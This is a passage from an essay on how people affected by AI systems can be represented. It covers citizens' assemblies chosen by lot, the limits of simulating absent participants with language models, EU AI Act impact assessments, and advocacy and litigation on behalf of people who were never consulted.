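Shared culture and obedience to management are also better reasons for letting employees run their own workplace than for letting them decide what happens to everyone else. The residents of Fung's polluting town share a culture and obey the same council, but their toxins still reach their neighbours. Similarly, an insurer's staff might vote for a system that leaves their own jobs intact but eliminates those that future applicants would have had.

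Much therefore depends on control by the state. On this argument, the boundary problem poses no specific threat there because the deciding group is the citizens. That works well enough for a company whose effects stay in one country. In the Portuguese case, American voters can influence the laws that govern the company, and Portuguese voters can influence the conditions of the release, but the Brazilian readers elect neither government. A Portuguese regulator could order the company to study the assistant's effects in Brazil, but if the regulator never did, no Brazilian could vote against the ministers responsible.

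## Can a sample of the public, real or simulated, stand in for everyone affected?

The Brazilian readers in the Portuguese example can't vote out any minister, and the applicant in Porto doesn't know that the assistant marked her down. An organiser can hold a citizens' assembly instead of searching for such people. The organiser chooses residents by lot and asks them to think about everyone, and the residents learn about a question, deliberate and make recommendations. A newer and cheaper idea is to prompt a language model to answer as the absent people would, but an assembly member can do several things that a simulation can't.

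### How a lottery fills the room

In November 2025 the University of Geneva and the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the organisers chose the members. The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random, balanced by age and sex. Each person received a letter with a questionnaire about AI, and 734 people answered it. Of these, 177 said they were willing and able to attend for four days.

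The organisers then drew 40 people in a weighted lottery. They set targets for age, sex, education and political views, and adjusted each volunteer's odds so that the group would come close to all the targets. People with a university degree made up 49.2% of the volunteers but 37.5% of the final group. When somebody declined, the organisers drew a replacement in the same way.

On the first two days, members heard from experts and two national politicians, and sorted their concerns into eight clusters. They cut these to five issues on the third day. On the fourth day, they wrote proposals, voted on competing versions and watched the organisers edit the text on a large screen.

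The lottery required only the statistical office's records of who lives where, not a list of people whom AI had harmed. A lottery suits harms that fall on nearly everyone, such as an online shop overcharging each customer by €6 a year, because almost any 40 residents will include customers. Paying the participants also gets around Olson's problem that nobody has enough at stake to do the work, and paying 40 people $500 each costs only $20,000, plus staff and rooms.

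Lists of residents have gaps too. The organisers of a 2026 assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, used voter and tax records to mail 15,000 letters, according to *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article sponsored by a company whose chief executive spoke at the assembly. To reach people without a permanent address, they also delivered about 250 letters by hand to social service organisations and care providers. But a list of county residents still leaves out people who live elsewhere and are affected by what the county does.

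Most people who receive a letter don't volunteer, and in Switzerland about 2.5% did. A weighted lottery can correct for education because the questionnaire asks about it, but not for traits it didn't measure, such as having two free weekends. The EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew little about AI. Very few of the 40 members were unemployed, although one of the five issues they chose was what should happen to people who lose their jobs to AI.

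### When the harm falls on one person in 200

A random group resembles the population in its large features, but it can easily miss a small group with a lot to lose. Suppose an AI system seriously harms 1 in 200 residents, and the organiser draws 40 people completely at random. Each draw has a 0.995 chance of picking somebody unharmed, so the chance that all 40 are unharmed is

0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.82

If a harm affects 1 in 200 people, about 82% of randomly selected assemblies of about 40 people would include nobody who has suffered it. In Snohomish County, which has over 870,000 residents, 1 in 200 is more than 4,000 people.

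| Share of residents harmed | Chance that 40 members include none of them | Chance that 1,000 members include none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.5% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 50 | 45% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 200 | 82% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 37% |

The organiser would need about 600 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one person from the 1 in 200. Even then, that person might not realise an AI system caused her problem, or might not want to describe it to strangers.

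The usual remedy is to over-select, which means giving a group more seats than its share of the population. If the organiser reserves six of the 40 seats for people who have suffered the harm, they will be present and none of them will be alone. But the organiser has to find them first. A benefits office could write to claimants whose payments it wrongly stopped, but nobody could write to the applicants a hiring system wrongly marked down, because nobody knows which ones they are.

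A partial solution is to over-select a larger group that probably contains the victims. Suppose a county's automated telephone line misunderstands callers with a certain dialect. One resident in 20 speaks it, and the line seriously fails one in ten of those speakers, so the victims are again 1 in 200 residents. If the organiser reserves eight seats for speakers of the dialect, the chance of including at least one victim rises from 18% to 57%. The organiser doesn't need to know who the victims are, but must already suspect that dialect matters. Over-selection therefore still requires naming a group, which the lottery was supposed to avoid, though the larger group is easier to name than the victims themselves.

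It may also be unfair if the assembly votes, because six seats out of 40 give 15% of the votes to 0.5% of the population. An organiser who thinks this is too much could invite the six as witnesses, who tell the members what happened to them but don't vote.

Members can also protect people who aren't in the room. In Snohomish, more than 95% of them supported a recommendation that a county employee check any algorithmic result that harms a resident and offer the resident a way to appeal. This would help even a victim nobody had thought of. Members could see the need for such a rule without sharing her experience, although she might have told them why people like her don't appeal.

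### From 40 residents to 29 votes

Snohomish County's assembly began after journalists reported that local officials in the area were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. Civic Genius, a non-profit programme, ran it over three weekends in May and June 2026. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* puts its size at 40 residents, but 32 came on the first day and 29 finished. Participants received $500 each for about 40 hours and could use free childcare, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026).

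Members heard from experts, discussed the county's existing AI tools in small groups, and acted out scenes such as a heart attack patient's call to an automated emergency line. They then drafted more than 50 recommendations and voted on them anonymously, approving the 35 that received at least 80% support. Among other things, they recommended that humans always make the final decision, that the county disclose when it uses AI to answer emails, and that a new oversight board of experts, residents and staff classify AI systems by risk.

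One recommendation, that the county "should utilize AI as a tool for employees" and not to replace a whole department or type of job, failed with 79% support. If all 29 members voted, that is 23 votes, and one more would have carried it. A different draw of residents could easily have produced that vote. If exactly 80% of the county agreed with a proposal, support in random groups of 29 would typically differ from 80% by about seven percentage points. A near miss like this is therefore weak evidence of what the county thinks. The assembly did report such proposals separately, as having "broad support", which is more informative than dropping them.

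The county council had passed a resolution supporting the assembly and agreed to receive its recommendations. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that members presented them in July and the council recognised their work, which is not the same as adopting the recommendations. *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reports that Jared Mead, one of the councillors behind the assembly, thought the council probably couldn't adopt everything but said he would be disappointed if it filed the recommendations away.

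The Swiss assembly wrote 20 proposals, half addressed to society and half to policymakers. They include a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. No authority had put the question to the assembly, so none had to respond, and the organisers' report records no official response. The report describes the results as a "working basis" for further reflection.

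In 2024, when scammers were using deepfakes of well-known people in online advertisements, Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random telephone numbers to ask what it should do. It then selected 447 people to deliberate at online tables of ten, as Tang, then the digital minister, recounts. Software helped run the discussion, but a member had to convince the other nine at the table before an idea went further. The assembly wanted platforms to label unsigned advertisements as probable scams and to pay for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, and it wanted the government to slow down services that refused to comply. According to Tang's website, audreyt.pages.dev, 85% of the members agreed. Tang says in an interview on archive.tw (2025) that the deliberation took place in March and that parliament passed one law in May and another in July.

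| Assembly | Members | Output | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2024 | 447 | Three main measures against scam advertisements | Two laws within months |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | 20 proposals | None recorded in the organisers' report |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 40 selected, 29 finished | 35 recommendations | Council received them and recognised the work |

The Taiwanese result is the most impressive of the three, but Tang helped to create the process and is not a neutral witness to its success. The case was also unusually favourable, because the harm was visible, hardly anyone defends fraud, and the new rules mainly burdened platforms. Parliament might have passed similar laws without an assembly. The assembly's clearest contribution may have been to show politicians that the public would not see rules on platforms as censorship.

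### The case for choosing by lot

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has been one of the main advocates of assemblies on AI. In Landemore (2023), she, Tang and Andrew Sorota called for a global process. She returned to the subject in August 2026 in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. The month before, more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed a statement urging economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act on AI. Landemore objects that the statement presents society only as a beneficiary, never as a participant. She thinks people will support a plan for AI if they helped to write it.

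A lottery has a practical advantage over an open meeting, which mostly attracts people who already follow politics. Mackey Guenther, a facilitator in Snohomish who used to collect residents' views for a nearby city, found that older, retired homeowners were often overrepresented, while young working families were absent. Assembly members also have time to change their minds. One software engineer arrived wanting to help the county get the most out of AI and left thinking more about its social effects. A woman who had hoped to stop everything came to see AI as useful for translation.

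Few of Snohomish's members could have judged how a language model works, so some people doubt that they should advise on it. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* replies that experts can say what is possible, but the public has to say what is desirable. That is mostly right. The members argued about whether an AI system should stay in use if it gets 15% of cases wrong, or only 5%, and the answer depends partly on how much error people will tolerate. But they also needed to know what the errors would be and how often the county's staff make them now, and for this they depended on whoever chose the speakers.

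### Who chooses the question and the experts

An assembly's organiser controls it less visibly than a manager who overrules a workshop. Members of the Snohomish assembly had to answer how the county should use AI, and the organisers brought them back to that question when they strayed. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that facilitators were "very dismissive about our environmental concerns". When members saw the list of AI tools already in use, including licence-plate cameras and a system that suggests questions to emergency operators, one asked why they were there at all.

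Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, answers that the group had to focus on what the county controls. A county can't regulate the whole AI industry, and 29 people can't discuss everything in six days. But the choice of question also made some answers unlikely. Youngblood praised the recommendations as easy to implement because they didn't include things like "banning all data centers". The member who had hoped to stop everything concluded that this was "completely not an option".

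The members did keep a narrower way to refuse. Their only unanimous recommendation was that the county should weigh the problem and the tool's accuracy and accountability, and use AI only where it is the best solution. Applied honestly, this rule would stop many individual projects.

The choice of experts can also steer an assembly. Snohomish's speakers included university researchers, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but no county employees. A councillor had recommended sending some, but the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members couldn't question the people they were writing rules for. In Switzerland, a professor from the centre that organised and partly funded the assembly gave the introductory talk and spoke again the next day. The members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example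 recipient.

This doesn't prove that the organisers influenced the result. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and 57% of the people in the earlier survey already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. But members can't easily notice an argument that nobody presented. They also saw AI more favourably by the end, which could be because they had learned more or because they had heard mainly from people who work on it. Running two assemblies on the same question, one organised by a university and the other by a trade union, would help show which explanation is right. Until then, organisers could at least let members call their own witnesses and let opponents of a project choose some of the speakers.

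All three assemblies could only make recommendations, which is a serious weakness if the people in charge dislike them. But an elected council has a better claim to make law, since nobody elected the 29 residents in Snohomish's assembly and their neighbours can't vote them out. A council could still bind itself to vote on every recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for each one it rejects. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that Snohomish's council had agreed to respond, which is a start, though a response can be much vaguer than a vote.

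An assembly is also temporary. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers focus too much on random selection and deliberation, and should instead study publics that last.

Detroit's campaigners kept returning to the city council for years, but Snohomish's members exchanged phone numbers and went home after the third weekend. If the county quietly drops their recommendations, nobody is responsible for objecting. The oversight board they proposed would help because it would still exist when the county buys its next system.

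### Taking the idea to the United Nations

A county assembly can't speak for people in other countries, so some advocates want assemblies to contribute to global decisions. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, set up by a General Assembly resolution, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) quotes António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, as saying it gave "every country a seat at the table".

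Giving every country a seat at a meeting doesn't let every affected person take part. Organisations had to apply for accreditation, and nobody could attend purely as an individual, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. For example, a translator who had lost her clients would have needed an organisation to send her.

A coalition of research institutes and campaign groups launched the Citizens' Track on AI in Geneva during the same meeting. In its white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies, Field Reid and colleagues (2026) ask practitioners to support community assemblies and funders to pay for them. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), the plan is for global institutions to engage the public from above, communities to hold their own assemblies, and "docking points"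 to connect the two. These are places in official processes where decision-makers hear and consider what assemblies concluded.

This is a sensible way to handle scale, because people in a Ugandan village could discuss the AI systems they encounter instead of sending one person to Geneva. But hearing and considering people's views is still consultation. The campaign is also at an early stage. In September 2026, Citizens' Track on AI was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, and the next Global Dialogue is due in 2027.

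Landemore's plan is faster and relies more on AI companies. In its first tier, chatbots with about a billion users each would ask people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and models would turn the replies into a draft global constitution within months. In the second, people would discuss the draft with each other online. In the third, local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would lead to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. She compares the constitution's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring.

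She acknowledges that the plan's first tier would reach a huge but possibly unrepresentative part of humanity, that companies with an interest in the result would own the tools, and that people who are affected by AI but don't use a chatbot would have to wait for the later tiers. She argues that early democratic constitutions also excluded people at first and that later generations corrected this. However, that took a very long time, and the excluded people had to fight for it.

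Even a global assembly chosen entirely by lot would often miss small groups. If a system seriously harmed four million people, about 1 in 2,000 worldwide, an assembly of 1,000 would have a 61% chance of including none of them.

### Asking a model to answer for the missing person

If a real sample is too small, an organiser may be tempted to simulate a larger one. A simulated participant is a language model prompted to answer as a particular person or a member of a group. It costs very little, is available for every weekend session, and can answer as the one person in 200 whom the lottery left out. It resembles Marek, the clinic's invented night porter, except that it can reply to questions.

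Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, found that simulated replies can be fairly accurate. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, as the person interviewed. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

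Participants repeated their own earlier answers only about 81% of the time, and the simulations matched their answers about 69% of the time. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a score of 0.85, where 1 would mean that the simulations matched participants' answers as often as participants repeated them. Simulations given only demographic details, such as age and race, scored 0.71.

To get the better score, the researchers had to find each person and interview her for two hours. An organiser who can do that could invite her instead. For someone who can't be found, the organiser has at best a demographic description.

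In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 human participants, covering 16 demographic identities. When the researchers asked a model to speak as a member of a group, its answers were often closer to what outsiders imagine members would say than to what members said. The answers also varied less than those of real members.

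They trace both problems to how models learn. People rarely state their identity when they write online, so a model asked to speak as a blind person draws partly on what sighted people write about blindness. Training also rewards a model for producing likely text, which favours a group's typical answer over its unusual ones.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can predict most individuals correctly and still miss a minority's views entirely. Suppose 70 of 100 tenants would accept an AI system that screens rental applications and 30 would refuse it. A model that predicts "accept" for every tenant is right 70% of the time but misses all 30 refusals. Those are the answers an organiser most needs when checking whether a system seriously harms a few people.

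Both studies used models that are now old. Newer ones may do better, but more capable models don't necessarily give more varied answers. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' own apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's and tended to be less diverse than those found across the world. The investigation didn't test how well models imitate particular people, so it is only indirect evidence about simulated participants.

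### A prediction is not permission

Even if a model could perfectly predict each tenant's answer, and the landlord knew that 30 would refuse, none of them would actually have refused. Similarly, a bank may be certain that a customer would accept a loan, but it can't charge her interest until she signs. Unlike a prediction, her consent changes what other people may do to her, because she gives it herself and could have withheld it.

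A forecast is also hard to check on the questions that matter most. Researchers can compare a simulated survey answer with a real one, but they have no real answer to compare when they simulate what a job applicant would think after four days of learning about a hiring system she has never heard of.

A simulated participant also can't hold anyone to account. It can't come back a year later to ask what happened to its recommendation, talk to a journalist, or vote against a councillor. The organiser writes its instructions and could keep changing them and rerunning it until the answers are convenient. Publishing the instructions and every run would make this easier to detect, but someone independent of the organiser would still have to check them.

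Simulations can be useful before designers consult real people. A designer could ask a model how a transcription tool might fail patients with different accents, and use the answers to decide which patient groups to telephone. A wrong answer would then waste a call. Simulation becomes a problem when the designer treats the model's answers as the patients' own and doesn't call them.

Members of a real assembly can't consent on behalf of their neighbours either, since the neighbours never authorised them. But they can resist the organisers, as happened in Snohomish when facilitators kept steering the discussion away from the environment. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own recommendations in their free time, and after some argument the organisers agreed to attach them to the final report.

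## What can advocates and the law do for people who were never consulted?

Snohomish County's assembly ended after its third weekend, so none of its members is responsible for helping a resident harmed by one of the county's AI systems next year. Ombudsmen, campaign groups and public lawyers do that work permanently. What they can achieve depends mostly on the law, which can require an organisation to consider the people affected before it uses an AI system and can allow somebody to object on their behalf.

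### A duty to name people but not to ask them

Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services. It also covers banks and insurers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Systems that run critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt.

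The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must list the categories of people and groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to each. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends a completed questionnaire to the national regulator.

Article 27 therefore requires deployers to name the groups affected, but not to convene them. A welfare office might have to list claimants who read the official language poorly, but it wouldn't have to speak to any of them. The law mentions involving affected people only in its preamble, where the European Commission's *Recital 96* suggests that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate". A recital helps courts interpret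 a law but doesn't impose duties of its own.

The duty also doesn't cover many of the people in earlier examples. An insurer must assess the AI that prices its health policies but not the AI that sorts its job applications, although both are high-risk under the law. A developer that releases a general-purpose assistant doesn't have to do an Article 27 assessment just because employers might later use it on applicants.

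ENNHRI (2025), a network of Europe's national human rights institutions, wants these assessments to require meaningful engagement with stakeholders throughout and to address collective and societal harm. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) warns that a simplified process could encourage a "tick box culture". *Proposing PaFRIA* offers deployers a participatory version of the assessment.

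It is reasonable to oppose compulsory participation because a small town can't hold workshops about every piece of software, and a duty to consult can turn into form-filling. A less demanding rule would have the deployer record, for each group on its list, whom it asked or why it asked nobody. The regulator could then easily see if, for example, a welfare office had consulted none of the five groups it listed.

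Other European laws already go further. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to assess risky uses of personal data in advance. Under its binding text, they must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives, though again only "where appropriate". Environmental law is stricter because it requires public participation, which would include the neighbours of a planned data centre.

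### The dates have moved

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts, start on 2 August 2028, but Article 27 doesn't cover those systems.

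Older systems get more time, or escape altogether:

| High-risk system that Article 27 covers | When the duty starts |
|---|---|
| Design first sold or used from 2 December 2027 | Before first use |
| Older design, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| Older design, used by a private bank or insurer | Only if the design changes significantly |

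Whether the duty applies depends on when the first unit of a design reached the market. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring product in 2029 may therefore be exempt if the supplier first sold the same design in 2027. Such exemptions spare companies the cost of reassessing products that already work, but borrowers have the same interests whether an old product or a new one scores them.

The Omnibus also lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, instead of writing the same thing twice. But a data protection assessment concentrates on the people whose data an organisation uses, so it may leave out a child whose family can't pay the rent after an office wrongly stops her father's benefits.

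### What advocates found in a city's register

An assessment helps outsiders only if they can find out what is in it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined the public algorithm register of an unnamed Dutch city, which they call "De Gemeente" ("the municipality"), to see how much the city reveals. The register listed 18 algorithms in use and two retired ones.

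The study focused on Avola, software that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies the written benefit rules and doesn't learn from data, and a caseworker makes the final decision. Eight people took part, none of them benefit claimants: four city employees, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman (which investigates residents' complaints about the city), and one adviser each from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation.

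After interviews and a first workshop on the register, six of the eight each spent 40 minutes adding missing people, links and questions to a large printed map of the system, then compared notes with the rest of their group. City staff met separately from the others. The researchers merged the six maps and applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. The analyst starts with a loss to prevent, such as wrongly refusing somebody benefits, then charts who controls whom and who reports to whom, and looks for actions or omissions that could lead to the loss.

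Suppose the city's record of a claimant's address is out of date. The Avola software classifies her as ineligible, and her caseworker accepts the result because the software only "implements the law". Her complaint goes back to the same caseworker. If nobody puts the complaints together, a fault that affects hundreds of people looks like hundreds of unrelated mistakes. She turns to the ombudsman, who obtains the city's impact assessment and learns that Avola passed "legal tests", but not what those tests covered. A lawsuit would then need evidence that nobody has collected.

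These scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, but there were gaps in the evidence. The register's entry on impact assessments was just the word "Yes". In the full document, which the city let the researchers read, the answer to a question about error measurements was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The Dutch assessment is meant to involve citizens and civil society, but the city lacked the capacity to involve them.

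The same thing could happen under Article 27, because its list of required contents doesn't include an error rate. Still, the city deserves some credit for opening its files, and de Troya and colleagues ask critics not to dismiss the efforts of short-staffed public offices as insincere. They also cite research suggesting that keeping a register prompts organisations to review their algorithms and the risks, even if few residents read it.

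The two kinds of advocates noticed different things. The civil society advisers asked who had taken part in the impact assessments and whether these covered the current version of Avola. The ombudsman's researchers found the map less useful, and one pointed out that the meeting between claimant and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it. They added counsellors and youth organisations that claimants might turn to for help. An organiser who invites only one kind of advocate will probably miss what the other would notice.

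De Troya and colleagues recommend involving more of these expert groups, since most efforts to improve registers have consulted the general public. That makes sense for checking technical documents. But an expert can't confirm that claimants worry most about out-of-date records, and nobody in the workshops could speak from experience of being refused benefits by this office.

### Who gave the advocate the job?

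A municipal ombudsman in the Netherlands gets its authority from the city council, which appoints the ombudsman and receives its reports. The city has to cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations. Civil society groups have no formal power over the city. They publish research, campaign and persuade people who do have that power.

How much authorisation an advocate needs depends on what she wants to do. A campaigner who points out that Avola has no published error rate doesn't need anyone's permission, because the city can check whether she is right. If she agrees on claimants' behalf that the city may keep Avola in return for better paperwork, she is making a concession that is theirs to make, and some of them may prefer to have no software at all.

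People also need a way to correct an advocate who gets their interests wrong:

| Advocate | Source of authority | How the people represented can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch municipal ombudsman | Appointment by the elected city council | Complain to the council or elect a different one |
| Campaign group | Its members and donors, or its own initiative | Leave, stop donating or contradict it in public |
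| US state attorney general | State law and, in most states, an election | Vote for somebody else |

All of these assume that people know the advocate is speaking for them. The applicant in Porto who doesn't know that an AI system marked her down won't know that a campaign group has described her problem wrongly. An advocate can partly make up for this by publishing whom she spoke to and where they disagreed, so that a journalist or a rival group can check her account.

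US courts have a stronger safeguard for class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. Before a settlement can bind the rest, the court must have them notified in a reasonable way and let them object. A city has every claimant's address, so it could do the same before it accepts a deal from a claimants' group. This wouldn't work for people nobody can list, so their advocate should be especially reluctant to sign anything away.

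### Forty-two attorneys general and one auction

Public officials can act for millions of people at once. Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its business. Users talk with the characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

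In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy court to step in before the Character.AI auction planned for 1 December. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that, according to California's attorney general, the sale would include chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It would also include risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it didn't sell personal information. Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) reports that the only bidder the company had disclosed was a firm set up a day before the company picked it.

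The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) shows that one state had already raised privacy concerns in October. No user had to hire a bankruptcy lawyer or prove that the sale would hurt her. The officials also objected before the auction. If an objection succeeds at that stage, it is better than compensation afterwards, because compensation can't restore a user's privacy once a buyer has read her chats.

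Their authority had gaps, however. Children can't vote for an attorney general. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) doesn't include Texas, and users in other countries have no attorney general in the coalition.

The company could also have asked people directly. It had an account for every user, so it could have messaged each of them, offering to delete their chats before the sale. Advocates are a poor substitute for asking people when each can answer for herself in ten seconds.

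### Suing to stop new models

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Public Citizen brought the suit with the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, as it reports in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

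According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the complaint cites cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, and the companies' own warnings that the technology could one day destroy humanity. The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. When Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) described the case a day later, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

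The groups have less authority than the attorneys general and are asking for much more. If advanced AI could kill everyone, everyone has an interest in the case, but some of them are patients who hope a better model will help find a treatment. Those patients never chose Public Citizen to speak for them and can't vote it out. A judge in San Francisco can decide whether the companies have broken California's law but is badly placed to weigh the hopes and fears of people worldwide.

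The groups can fairly reply that nobody else has consulted these people either. The developers decide on releases themselves, and Congress has so far not regulated the technology. A lawsuit at least makes the companies answer in public, and it may push legislators to decide the question.

### Proving that it happened to you

Before a court considers any of this, the groups must show that they are entitled to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, and a catastrophe that hasn't happened has not yet caused any such loss.

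An organisation can sometimes meet this test with losses of its own. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted that staff time diverted to countering a practice can count as a loss. The groups' right to sue may therefore depend on whether their employees have worked against the practice, which has little to do with how dangerous the models are. California's attorney general could sue under the same law without having lost anything.

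Courts have good reasons to require plaintiffs to show a personal injury. An injured person usually knows the facts and cares about the result, and the requirement keeps people who merely dislike a policy from challenging it in court after losing an election. But it also blocks many claims about diffuse harm, even when the harm is certain.

Take again the hiring system that marks down people who took a year off to care for a parent. Suppose that at one employer it rejects 400 of them, and that a fair system would have rejected 350 of the same people. The system therefore wronged 50 applicants, but nobody can tell which 50. For any one of the 400, the chance that the fault made the difference is

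50 ÷ 400 = 12.5%

If a court asks each applicant to show that the fault more likely than not caused her rejection, all 400 lose, including the 50 who were rejected because of it. Some discrimination laws make this easier by requiring the employer to justify itself once an applicant has shown good reason for suspicion. But she would need the employer's figures to show this, and the law may not protect carers as a group.

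An organisation that could sue without having been harmed itself wouldn't have to find the 50. It could show that the system rejects too many carers and ask the court to order the employer to fix it. Such an order would protect future applicants, but it wouldn't settle who should receive compensation for past rejections.

Smuha adds two obstacles. Often only the person whose right is at stake can invoke it, so a campaign group can't do it for her. She may also have consented to the practice in exchange for a service, which weakens any challenge by others who suffer from it. Individual rights do sometimes protect a whole society. In Smuha's example, the Urgenda case of 2019, the Dutch supreme court upheld an order that the government cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. But such cases typically still require somebody to show individual harm.

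### What environmental law offers

Environmental law faced this problem earlier, because a factory's smoke may do a little damage to everyone without harming any one person enough for a lawsuit. Smuha proposes that the EU apply three tools from environmental law to AI.

One option is public monitoring by a body like the European Environment Agency, which gathers independent information on the state of the environment. A similar body could monitor how AI systems affect equality or the rule of law. Another option is to give people access to information. Anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and authorities must publish some of it without being asked. Smuha would apply the same rules to information about AI systems that public authorities use, including those they buy from private suppliers, and would ideally let researchers, journalists and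 civil society groups audit the systems.

The last is access to justice, which would let members of the public challenge a government's decision to use an AI system if the government had skipped a proper impact assessment or ignored their right to take part. They would not have to show that the system had harmed them.

The Dutch city shows why advocates need these tools together. A campaigner with only a right to information would have received the statement that errors were too marginal to count. Someone must first require the city to count the errors, or it will have nothing useful to disclose. If the city still refuses, she needs a court or regulator that can order it to count them.

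The draft AI Act that Smuha wrote about in 2021 gave neither citizens nor civil society groups a right to complain to the regulator. The final law lets people complain if they have grounds to think somebody has broken it, even if they aren't victims. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the EU's AI Office can investigate after such a complaint, but a complainant can't make it act. The AI Office has four months to tell a national authority whether it will take up that authority's request, but the amendments don't apply this deadline to complaints from the public.

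Consumers have a stronger route. A 2020 EU directive lets approved consumer organisations ask a court to stop a company's illegal practice without proving that any consumer lost money. The directive now also covers breaches of the AI Act, a change the Omnibus put into effect on 27 July 2026, so these organisations could act against a company that breaks the Act in dealing with its customers. Job applicants and welfare claimants aren't customers, so they would need a similar right of their own.

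Kommerskollegium is more cautious and proposes no new legislation. It wants authorities to enforce existing rules more strongly, with better access to companies' data and better tools for assessing risks. This would be quicker than creating new rights, but it leaves the decision to act with the authorities. If a regulator is short of staff or reluctant to take on a large company, people outside it can only complain again.

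### Delay, expense and the best-organised groups

Legal remedies often arrive late. A lawsuit can take years, while developers replace their models within months, so a court may rule on a model that nobody uses any more. By then the translator in Lisbon may have left her profession. Court orders that block a deployment before it starts avoid this problem, but they require a judge to act on a prediction. If the prediction is wrong, people lose the benefits of a system that would have done no harm.

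Lawsuits also cost money, even for defendants who win. The Dutch city already lacked the staff to complete its assessment properly. If every gap in its register could lead to a lawsuit, it might publish less, or give up software that was getting claimants their money faster. The US Clean Water Act offers a useful compromise by generally requiring citizens to give a polluter 60 days' notice before suing. A city given the same notice could count its errors and publish the result without anyone needing to go to court.

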